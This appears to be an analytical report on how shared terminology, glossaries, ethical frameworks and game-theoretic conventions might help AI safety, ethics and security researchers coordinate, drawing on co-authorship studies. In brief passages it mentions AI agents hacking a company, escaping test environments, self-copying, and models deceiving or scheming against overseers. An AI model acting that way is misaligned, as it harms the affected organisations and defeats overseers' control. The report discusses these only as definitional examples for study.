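# Shared vocabularies and shared ethical frameworks for coordination in AI research: what has been tried and what has worked

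## What shared vocabularies and ethical frameworks are, and what would count as success

Research on artificial intelligence involves computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and civil servants, who use many of the same words, such as "safety", "alignment", "risk" and "incident", in different senses. Standards bodies, governments and researchers have responded with glossaries, lists of harms and statements of ethical principle. They hope that people will find it easier to work together if they mean the same thing by their words or commit to the same principles. Coordination here means only that several people or institutions adjust their actions to fit together.

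### The case of "alignment"

People loosely call an AI system aligned if it does what people want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that a proper definition must also answer which thing has to match and what it has to match. They find three sets of answers in the machine-learning literature.

Many engineers call a system aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users or developers give it. They compare its measurable behaviour with what the developer intended. OpenAI's researchers used the word this way in their paper on InstructGPT, a language model they trained to follow instructions. They wrote that a model is not aligned with its users if it gives untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers.

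Other researchers judge AI systems by whether they are good for society. They would call a recommender system misaligned if it left its users addicted or polarised, even if it maximised clicks exactly as its owner wished, because they assess the system as people use it.

Another group worries about future systems more capable than humans, and calls a system aligned if its goals would not lead it to take control. The phrase "AI alignment" began with this group around 2016, and academics and industry researchers later adopted it.

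If members of these groups sat on one funding panel, they might all vote for more alignment research without agreeing on what to fund. One might propose work on hallucinations (a language model's confident false statements) because they spread misinformation. Another might object that a more competent model, with a better grasp of its own situation, may also be better at deceiving the people who oversee it. Jha and colleagues give hallucination as one of their main examples of such a conflict, but they argue for it rather than measure it. They leave it to later experiments to test whether models that hallucinate less are also more able to scheme.

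The same ambiguity appears in legislation. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for evaluation with appropriate technical tools. Jha and colleagues point out that its discussion of auditing does not distinguish between the different senses of alignment. One auditor could test a model for demographic bias, another could test whether it can copy itself to other computers without help, and both could report that they had audited its alignment.

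Not everyone thinks the senses compete. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that helps people flourish, treats following human intentions as a building block for more ambitious goals, because developers who cannot get a system to follow intentions are unlikely to get it to serve richer ones. That seems right, and Jha and colleagues grant that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, helps with several goals at once. But a common foundation doesn't settle what to build next, which is what the funding panel was arguing about. Writers also differ on whether one sense includes another. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, treats alignment and control as separate problems, so an AI system that escaped human control could still count as aligned because it went on to promote human welfare. A researcher who uses "aligned" to mean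 "does not take over" would find that close to a contradiction.

### Safety, security and misalignment

The word "safety" has a similar history. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI researchers equate a safe system with one that meets its intent. In safety engineering, the discipline behind aircraft and industrial plant, meeting the intent is only a system requirement, and safety concerns the harm a system can do even while meeting it. A team that equates the two can miss safety requirements. In her example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. It also has a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

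Khlaaf also distinguishes a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from a risk, which accounts for the harm's likelihood and severity. AI papers often use the two words interchangeably, so readers can mistake a list of things that might go wrong for an assessment of how much they matter.

People also use "security" inconsistently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for unintended failures and "security" for deliberate attacks, but reports that technical and policy people frequently use the terms interchangeably. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of advanced AI on national security.

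Differences in how misalignment is defined matter most when someone counts incidents, because two registers could have quite different totals with no error in either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) separates two definitions, the first being departure from a target fixed in advance and the second being harmful outcome. The evaluation organisation METR used "misalignment incident" for a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, knowing that their developers did not intend the attack. That case counts under both definitions. An agent that breaks out of its test environment but damages nothing counts only under the first, while the second alone covers a system that causes serious harm by following its instructions.

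### Who would have to coordinate, and on what

In this report, the AI safety community means researchers concerned mainly with loss of control, misuse and failures of capable systems. The AI ethics community means researchers concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the social harms of systems already in use. Each community mostly cites its own members. Security researchers, many of them from conventional cybersecurity, are a third group with their own methods. The other groups are developers, standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and governments, which write the rules and run some of the testing institutes.

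These groups do meet. Singapore hosted a conference on AI safety in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), the resulting report, lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Huawei, from the British, Korean and Japanese government institutes, and from civil-society bodies such as the Partnership on AI.

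The document also gives a fair picture of what there is to coordinate on. It mainly sets out which research problems should get money and attention first. Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious incidents and agreed thresholds at which a risk requires action. They also want evaluators to record the system version, set-up, task and success criteria, because without these nobody can tell whether two laboratories ran comparable tests. The report is not a policy document, but they hope it will inform standards and rules.

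These activities probably need common words to different degrees. A research agenda can be somewhat vague, since each laboratory will interpret its part anyway. A joint incident database won't work with vague terms, and a law with penalties needs the most precise terms.

Gekker and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society to score possible priorities for AI security. Fourteen people took part in the scoring workshop, and seven more judged how hard each priority would be to achieve. A standard terminology ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. The experts thought it would be a low-effort improvement, but not a decisive one. Although this is a sensible starting assumption, it reflects a small panel's expectations about one field and is not evidence that a standard terminology works.

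### The tools

A shared vocabulary, or glossary, is a list of terms with definitions that several groups agree to use, or at least to consult. A glossary meant for use is a rather different product from one meant for consultation. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, compiled NIST's glossary from standards, journals, textbooks and other sources. It defines 511 terms and gives two or more definitions for 218 of them. The compilers wanted to make readers aware of the different meanings in use, and expressly did not want to declare one of them correct. The Singapore report's glossary gives one definition per term, and Bengio and colleagues say that these definitions fix usage for that report only. Their definition of "alignment" covers intended behaviour, goals and values, but does not specify whose intentions count.

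A taxonomy of harm is a set of categories for sorting the harms or risks of AI systems. Researchers have published dozens. *AI Technology Concepts* (Golpayegani and Pandit, 2026) includes one that groups AI risks under data, security attacks, models, systems, users and bias, with subdivisions. For instance, bias from the way people labelled the data comes under data bias.

An ontology is a vocabulary that also specifies how its concepts relate, often in a form that software can read. In the larger work by Golpayegani and Pandit, which is an ontology, relations such as "hasRisk" and "hasConsequence" connect the terms, so an adversarial attack (an input designed to make a model err) can be the source of one risk and the consequence of another. The ontology also distinguishes three things that people call "AI": a technique (a neural network), a capability (recognising faces) and a purpose (checking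 someone's identity). Golpayegani and Pandit admit that the field has no uniform vocabulary and that theirs records one group's choices.

A crosswalk is a table that maps the terms of one framework onto those of another without replacing either. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's media regulator published a crosswalk between the American framework for managing AI risk and Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* says a company that has adopted one framework can use the table to see how far it has met the criteria of the other. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which collects such tables, warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement or mean that either framework fully covers the other.

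An ethical framework is a stated set of principles or commitments meant to guide the decisions of those who adopt it. For example, according to an EU–US terminology paper that NIST has published, the European Union's expert group on AI requires "trustworthy AI" to be lawful, ethical and robust. Adopting a framework is a greater commitment than adopting a glossary, because a company can accept every definition in a glossary without taking on any obligations. As with a glossary, though, people still have to interpret terms such as "ethical" and "robust" before they can act on them.

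### Four tests of success

Supporters of these tools tend to report whatever success is easiest to show, usually the number of adopters. It helps to ask four questions about each tool.

1. Was it taken up? Do the people it is for adopt it, cite it or write it into their own documents?
2. Do they apply it alike? Given the same case, do different users reach the same classification or verdict?
3. Do they understand it alike? Do they mean the same thing by the terms, so that they would also agree about the reasons and about cases nobody has met yet?
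4. Did changed conduct follow? Do they act differently afterwards, in ways that fit together better?

People can adopt the same term and still apply it differently, as the two auditors of "alignment" did with the phrase from the AI Act. More subtly, they can agree on a definition and not use it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests that many safety researchers would agree, if asked, that their field covers any research aimed at preventing harm from AI. In practice, they often treat research on some of those harms as marginal to the field or outside it.

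People can apply a term uniformly without understanding it the same way. Suppose two people sort reports of AI incidents, all describing systems that disobeyed their operators and hurt someone. If one sorter defines an incident as disobedience and the other as injury, they will agree on every report until one describes a system that disobeyed but hurt no one. Finding the difference earlier requires asking for their reasons or giving them unusual cases. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing whether proposed definitions improve comprehension across different audiences, which is a step in this direction. They also caution that some disputes over terms reflect real differences in assumptions or goals. In those cases, better definitions can only show people where they disagree.

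Finally, understanding a shared framework does not by itself give people a reason to act on it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they attribute the failure to use them to weak incentives and accountability. When conduct does change after people adopt a common framework, the framework may not be the cause, since a new law, a scandal or a commercial worry could have led to both the adoption and the change.

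A tool can fail one of these tests and pass a later one. A crosswalk may let a company satisfy regulators in two countries even if the regulators never share a term. The NIST glossary deliberately gives several meanings for many words, so it would be a poor tool for getting people to classify things the same way, but it could still help two readers discover that they had been talking about different things.

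### Measuring whether people apply a category alike

Of the four tests, uniform application has the most settled statistics. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, but people who guess will also agree some of the time. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the example of two observers who each toss a fair coin to choose between two categories and match on half their cases.

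Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $P_o$ for the share of cases on which the annotators actually agree and $P_e$ for the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

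Suppose two annotators read 100 incident reports and decide whether the cause of each was misuse or malfunction. They agree on 70. Each chose "misuse" for half the reports and "malfunction" for the other half, so by chance they would both choose "misuse" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the reports and both choose "malfunction" on another 0.25. Expected agreement is 0.5, or 50 reports. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. The annotators' agreement beyond chance is 40% of the maximum possible, a much weaker result than 70% raw agreement implies.

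An agreement score of 0.4 is "fair" on a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch that many researchers use, where "fair" covers 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" covers 0.41 to 0.60. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that its boundaries are arbitrary. How much agreement people need depends on what they will do with the categories.

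Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If the annotators still agree on 70 of the 100 reports, but each labels 80 of them "misuse", chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.32, about 0.06. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky unless the categories were about equally common in both. A high kappa shows only that the annotators agree with each other, which they will also do if they have learned the same mistake.

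## Theory: why a common language might help people coordinate, and why it might not

Philosophers, economists and sociologists have long argued about how much people must agree on before they can act together. Some treat a common language as the basis of coordination, while others point to groups that cooperated for decades without one.

### Conventions and common ground

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis started from situations in which people care more about making the same choice than about which choice they make. Most drivers don't mind whether traffic keeps left or right, as long as everyone keeps to the same side. A convention, in Lewis's sense, is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to conform if others do, and they all know this about one another. Lewis thought that language rests on conventions. A safety engineer calls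 something a "hazard" because she expects her colleagues to understand the word as she does, and if they stopped doing so, she would have no reason to keep using it.

The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for what two speakers both know and take each other to know. Strangers can infer a lot of it from each other's profession. When one cybersecurity specialist tells another that a model is "secure", both are thinking about protection against attackers. A specialist in industrial safety might think the word means only that the model is reliable, and the conversation could continue for some time before anyone noticed the misunderstanding. Psychologists have tested parts of Clark's account in the laboratory.

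A glossary can give people common ground they would otherwise lack, but only if each expects the others to use it too. On this view, seeing others use the glossary matters as much as having good definitions.

### A game in which a standard helps

Suppose two institutes, A and B, want to merge their records of AI incidents. A wants "incident" to include near misses, and B wants it to cover only events that caused harm. They can merge the records only if they agree on a definition, and the institute whose definition they use gains a little more because it has nothing to relabel. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

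| | B counts near misses | B counts only harm |
|---|---|---|
| A counts near misses | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A counts only harm | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Economists call a game with this structure the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple choosing an evening out. Either match is stable because neither institute would gain by switching alone, but that doesn't tell them which match to aim for. If they have to guess, the equilibrium is for each to choose its own definition with probability 0.6. A then expects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from its own definition and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from B's, so it can't do better by changing its probabilities. The two match only 48% of the time, and each expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if they agreed to use the other's definition.

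Now suppose ISO publishes the harm-only definition and each institute expects the other to use it. A gets 2 if it follows the standard and 0 if it doesn't, so ISO doesn't need the power to punish anyone.

The institutes could instead talk before choosing a definition. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied games of this type, in which he includes the choice of compatibility standards. He found that talk brings partial coordination, but can't bring complete coordination if the players disagree even slightly about which outcome is better. Suppose that in the incident game both institutes announce a definition at the same moment, follow the announcements if they match, and go back to guessing if they don't. In equilibrium, each announces its own definition about 69% of the time. They end up matching in about 70% of cases, and each expects about 1.75, which is a clear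 improvement but still below 2.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that with enough rounds of talk each side can expect at least what it would get from the other's favourite outcome, which here is 2. But haggling can use up much of the potential gain, so a rigid convention may do better than talk when nobody knows who is in charge. They cite experiments on a somewhat similar game in which players coordinated much better with one-way communication than with two-way communication. The comparison is imperfect, because many players in those experiments announced moves they had no incentive to carry out.

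The standard works here because a definition is worth nothing to either party unless the other uses it too. If A's national law required it to count near misses, so that its own definition was worth 2.5 to it whatever B did, A would ignore the ISO standard. The best the two could manage might then be a crosswalk between their definitions, or parallel glossaries like those that American and Chinese experts have written.

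### A game in which it doesn't

Two AI developers agree on exactly which tests make up "full safety testing." Each must decide whether to finish the tests before releasing a model or cut them short and release sooner. Their payoffs follow a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Farrell and Rabin use for two colleagues choosing between high and low effort.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
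|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A cuts testing short | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If developer B tests fully, developer A gets 8 by cutting its tests short and 7 by finishing them. If B cuts its tests short, A gets 6 by doing the same and 5 by finishing. B faces the same choice, so both cut their tests short and get 6, although each would have got 7 if both had tested fully. A better glossary would not change this outcome, because neither developer has misunderstood any terms.

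Real developers may find it easier to cooperate than this suggests. Farrell and Rabin note that in experiments with moderate stakes, people often behave as though they prefer to cooperate if the other side does, which turns the dilemma back into a coordination problem. Repetition also helps, since each developer can threaten to stop testing if its rival does. That threat only works if each can tell whether the other has broken the agreement. A precise definition helps them tell, though it doesn't supply the penalty.

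### When words alone change behaviour

Economists call talk "cheap" when it costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin argue that such talk can be useful but doesn't reliably lead people to a good outcome. They use two tests to judge whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true, and self-committing if being believed would give the speaker a reason to carry it out.

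"We will use the harm-only definition" passes both tests, but "We will finish our safety tests" fails both in the game above. A developer would want its rival to believe it would finish the safety tests whether or not it planned to finish them, and being believed wouldn't make finishing them more profitable.

The stag hunt is a harder case. Suppose two laboratories could build a shared testing facility. If both invest, each gets 9. If only one invests, it gets 0 and the other, which keeps using its own tools, gets 8. If neither invests, each gets 7. A promise to invest is self-committing, because a laboratory that expects its partner to invest does best by investing too. But it isn't self-signalling, because a laboratory that plans to stay out would still rather its partner invested (8 instead of 7). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises shouldn't be believed. Farrell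 and Rabin acknowledge the force of his argument but suspect that talk would do "a good deal" to bring about joint investment. Their disagreement matters because many proposals for cooperation on AI safety probably resemble this game more than either of the other two.

Conflicts of interest also limit how precisely people can communicate, a result Farrell and Rabin take from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator thinks every value is equally likely and has only the developer's report to go on. If the developer always wants the regulator to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth, the regulator can't trust exact figures, because it knows the developer would understate them.

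Reports in coarse categories can be credible. Suppose the developer reports "low" for any danger level up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator then estimates 0.35 on hearing "low" and 0.85 on hearing "high". A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants the regulator to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two reports. A developer with a safer model prefers to report "low" and one with a more dangerous model prefers "high", so both tell the truth. This degree of conflict allows at most two levels, and if the developer wanted to understate the danger by 0.25 or more, its reports would convey no information. Even if a standards body defined ten levels of danger, the reports would convey no more than two levels could, unless someone tested the model independently.

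All of this assumes that the players share a language rich enough to express what they mean. Farrell and Rabin call this the rich-language assumption, under which a listener may disbelieve a message but can always understand it. People who use "alignment" in three senses don't meet that condition. A glossary could help them meet it, but any conflict of interest between them would remain.

### Cooperation without shared meaning

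Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". They studied the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley from 1907 to 1939, where the people involved did well without a common understanding of their work. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment affects evolution. Annie Alexander, the heiress who paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's animals and had little interest in theory. Trappers wanted to be paid, amateur collectors liked camping and collecting, and the university wanted money and prestige.

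Their explanation relies partly on what they call boundary objects, which are things several groups share that are adaptable enough to suit each group's purposes and stable enough for all of them to recognise. A preserved animal could be both a hobbyist's trophy and a data point in a theory of species distribution. California was also a boundary object, because conservationists, university administrators and Grinnell all had their own reasons for caring about the same territory.

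But the museum also had strict rules. Grinnell required collectors to preserve and label each animal in a set way and to record its habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is just dead meat. Amateurs could follow these instructions without learning any ecology, because the instructions covered only how to do the work, not what it meant or why it mattered. Star and Griesemer think the museum needed both the boundary objects and the standard methods.

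An AI incident database could work similarly. Everyone would fill in the same form, recording the system's version, what it did and who was affected. One researcher could then search the reports for deception and another could search them for discrimination. But the shared form would not be enough to publish a yearly total, because people would also have to agree on which reports to count.

We can't tell from one successful museum how often such arrangements fail, and Star and Griesemer call their discussion suggestive rather than conclusive. They also admit that they tell the director's and the sponsor's stories much more fully than the collectors'. Alexander's money must have helped as well. She once wrote that she kept on a trapper even though he broke the animals' skulls and resented the extra care she asked for in skinning.

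In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared the theorists, experimenters and instrument makers of twentieth-century physics to peoples who trade goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean. Groups in such "trading zones" work out a simplified contact language, which can grow into a full language over time. In Galison's account, the physicists develop shared words by working together, and only for that joint work.

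### Agreeing on what to do, for different reasons

Constitutional law scholars, above all Cass Sunstein, have made a similar argument about incompletely theorised agreements, in which the parties agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas write that these agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

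They propose the same approach for researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about more advanced future systems. Both groups might support norms of caution about publishing research that others could misuse. The first group would be concerned about criminals, misinformation and the abuse of vulnerable people, and the second about the dangers of developing advanced AI in the open.

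Stix and Maas also argue from history that a united community has more influence on policy. In the 1970s, biologists met at Asilomar to set common standards for work with recombinant DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defence helped make possible the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public quarrel in 2003 and arguably missed their chance to influence policy. These cases are better evidence for collaboration in general than for agreement without common reasons. The opponents of missile defence, for instance, succeeded partly by spreading a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence works.

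Stix and Maas acknowledge that parties who have never examined their reasons for agreeing don't know where their agreement ends, so it may break down when the technology changes. They add that agreeing early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. They worry most about agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, because it makes the disagreement harder to discuss and produces no action. An agreement on action also needs some common vocabulary. Two groups that support "restricting" the publication of dangerous research must mean the same thing by "restricting", even if they never settle what makes the research dangerous.

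John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus requires more than agreement on particular decisions. People with incompatible moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and don't need to discover the true morality. He considered human rights as one candidate. Agreement on particular decisions would probably not be enough for his purpose, because a widely used AI system will encounter many cases that nobody has decided in advance.

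### Testing whether a dispute is about words

These theories leave researchers who disagree without a way to tell whether a glossary would help. The philosopher David Chalmers offers one in *Verbal Disputes*. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His example, from William James, is a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, its side and its back.

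The method of elimination has three steps.

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it on which the parties still disagree, and whose settlement would at least partly settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

The funding panel's argument over hallucination is a good test case. One member says that reducing hallucination is alignment research, and another says it isn't. Suppose the panel replaces "alignment" with two stipulated terms, alignment₁ for reliably doing assigned tasks and alignment₂ for not seeking control. Both members will probably accept that fewer hallucinations improve alignment₁, so that part of their disagreement was about the word "alignment".

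The members still disagree about whether a model that hallucinates less would also be better at deceiving its overseers, and they can state that question without the word "alignment". They may also disagree about whether present misinformation deserves the money more than a future loss of control. In Chalmers's terms, this dispute is partly verbal. How far a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the words they use. If two other researchers used the same words but agreed on the facts and the budget, their dispute would be wholly verbal.

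Chalmers allows that barring a word may leave people unable to state a real disagreement if it is their language's only word for a basic concept. His example is a language whose only moral term is "good". He thinks such exceptions are rare in English. Words like "fair" might still cause trouble, since people who try to avoid them tend to use another moral word instead.

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that we should declare a philosophical dispute over if it is merely verbal, but that advice doesn't carry over to law. Chalmers points out that what counts as "murder" may in some sense be a verbal question and still seriously affect people's lives. If a statute requires companies to report every "serious incident", a company and its regulator can agree on everything that happened and still have good reason to dispute what the phrase covers.

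Agreement can also be merely verbal. Two companies may both promise "responsible" development but mean different things by it. The same method should expose this, by asking each company to say what it has promised to do without using the word "responsible".

### Objections to fixing definitions, and the replies

Gekker and colleagues favour common terminology for AI security but warn against settling it too soon, because an early standard can suppress useful variety in how people approach a problem. According to the theory of conventions, the damage might last because once everyone expects everyone else to use a definition, nobody gains by abandoning it alone, even if all would prefer another. Farrell and Rabin make a similar point about people who forgot to say where in New York they would meet. They might all go to Grand Central Station, however inconvenient it was for them.

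Stix and Maas argue that waiting is also risky, because the framing of AI policy will become fixed anyway as the public forms its views and interest groups take positions. Researchers who put off the choice may find that others have made it. Gekker and colleagues would standardize terms only where confusion has serious consequences, and would keep a "living" glossary that records competing meanings. This seems a sensible compromise for research, where people can tolerate several senses of a word, but it doesn't help the two institutes, which have to choose one sense for their incident records.

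Another objection is that a common language favors whoever chooses it. In the incident game, the institute whose definition is adopted gets 3 and the other gets 2. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *boundary object* describes a study of archaeological reports by the information scientist Isto Huvila, who argues that creating a boundary object always expresses hegemony to some degree, so people can't treat such objects as politically neutral. One reply is that the institute that gets 2 still does better than it would by guessing. If there are several terms to settle, the institutes could also take turns and average 2.5 each. Taking turns is fair to the two institutes but not necessarily to anyone else. If both agreed to count only physical injuries, their records would leave out people whom a biased system had refused a loan, and the game's payoffs don't include those people's losses.

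Meanings also drift, as the meaning of "alignment" did when engineers adopted the word. Gekker and colleagues want glossary projects to plan for upkeep from the start. But revising a definition can make this year's count of incidents incomparable with last year's. Dating each version would at least show readers when the definition changed. Procedures may change less than concepts. Fifty years after the period Star and Griesemer studied, the museum's staff still taught Grinnell's methods, though they found them quaint and overly fastidious.

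### What the evidence should show

If Lewis and Clark are right, groups that adopt a common definition should misunderstand each other less and classify cases more similarly, especially when everyone knows the others have adopted it. Definitions that leave nobody much worse off should spread without enforcement. If many organisations visibly adopted a glossary but its users still classified cases as differently as before, that would be evidence against this view.

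Farrell and Rabin's analysis suggests that shared terms will help less when people's interests conflict. They should change conduct when people already want to do things the same way, as with reporting forms. They should have little effect on promises that go against the promiser's interests and that nobody checks. We would also expect companies to prefer vague language for facts they would rather play down. If voluntary codes with exact definitions and no monitoring regularly led companies to give up profit, that would be evidence against the theory.

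If Star and Griesemer, and Galison, are right, people should be able to work together productively even when they describe what the work is about differently. Shared forms and procedures should help more than agreed definitions of broad concepts, and the vocabularies that last should be small and grow out of joint work. Projects that had good forms but still collapsed because people disagreed about the meaning of "safety" or "harm" would be evidence against this view.

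If Stix and Maas are right, we would expect agreements on specific actions to produce more than agreements on general principles, and organisations with nearly identical principles to give conflicting answers about specific cases. Chalmers's method should divide AI disputes fairly sharply into those that end soon after the parties define their terms and those that continue in different words, perhaps more fiercely, once both sides can see what they disagree about.

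## Publication records and surveys: how far apart the research communities are

People who rarely work together have few chances to notice that they use a word differently. Publication records show which AI researchers write papers together and whose arguments they discuss, and surveys show which terms and ideas experts know. Neither measures misunderstanding directly, because two groups can agree or disagree on what "risk" means whether or not they work together.

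### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They started with 102,329 papers and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing"). They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. They needed this second step because, in a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 41% of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords matched 56%.

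Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to assign each paper to a community. Papers with only safety keywords counted as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. Fewer than one paper in ten was mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers and built a network of the 4,564 people who had at least two papers in the collection.

They found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one community. Their separate percentages for safety and ethics imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 two ethics authors, and 17 a safety author and an ethics author. If the same authors had kept the same number of links but chosen partners without regard to field, only about 51 in 100 links would have stayed within one community.

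The separation may be less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests. In the network, 51% of authors were mixed, meaning their papers used both sets of keywords. The published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation used two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only authors whose papers used one set of keywords.

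Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers carry over 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results in the body of the paper are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most co-author networks have a few very prolific people whom many chains pass through, so the 88.1% figure is weak evidence of a bottleneck specific to safety and ethics. Removing the 400 best-connected people raised the share of internal links to 90.7%, which is a better sign that prolific authors matter.

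The distances between authors are also smaller than talk of a schism implies. Chains of co-authors connected, within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. They connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. This is perhaps because AI ethics is spread over several disciplines.

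The study can't show that vocabulary causes the divide. Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by vocabulary, so they would have found two vocabularies whatever kept the authors apart. The difference in vocabulary could also be a result of the divide, since people who share a supervisor, a funder and a subject tend to pick up the same words. The keyword lists also separate some terms that mean nearly the same thing. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper about why a model refused someone a loan could be sorted into either group depending on which word its authors chose.

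Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, citing separate conferences, departments and funding sources. If that's right, a shared glossary would mostly address an effect of the separation rather than its causes. They also acknowledge that co-authorship measures only active collaboration. By that measure, a safety researcher who reads ethics papers every week but never writes one with an ethicist looks the same as one who ignores them.

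### Whether papers engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields. They sorted 3,555 papers by origin instead of by keyword. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and include preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out.

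They distinguish four ways in which a paper can treat the tension between AI safety and AI ethics. In radical confrontation, authors try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they ignore its arguments. In compartmentalised coexistence, they cover its topics but avoid the points of conflict. In critical bridging, they set out where the fields disagree and look for problems both could work on.

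Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted thousands of papers by having the language model GPT-6 Luna score each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions. A paper that cites the other field in passing gets a 2, and one that discusses its positions gets at least a 3. Integration measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper gets a 3 if it argues that a problem belongs to both fields, and a 4 if it builds a joint method or proposal. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so papers fall into four groups according to whether they score high or low on each scale.

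| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers they scored. (They could not obtain the full text of the other 19.)

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Agreement between their scores and the model's, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when they found the reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures aren't an independent check, because they had read the model's reasons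 before rescoring, so the earlier, middling figures are a better guide to how closely two readers would agree when using these scales.

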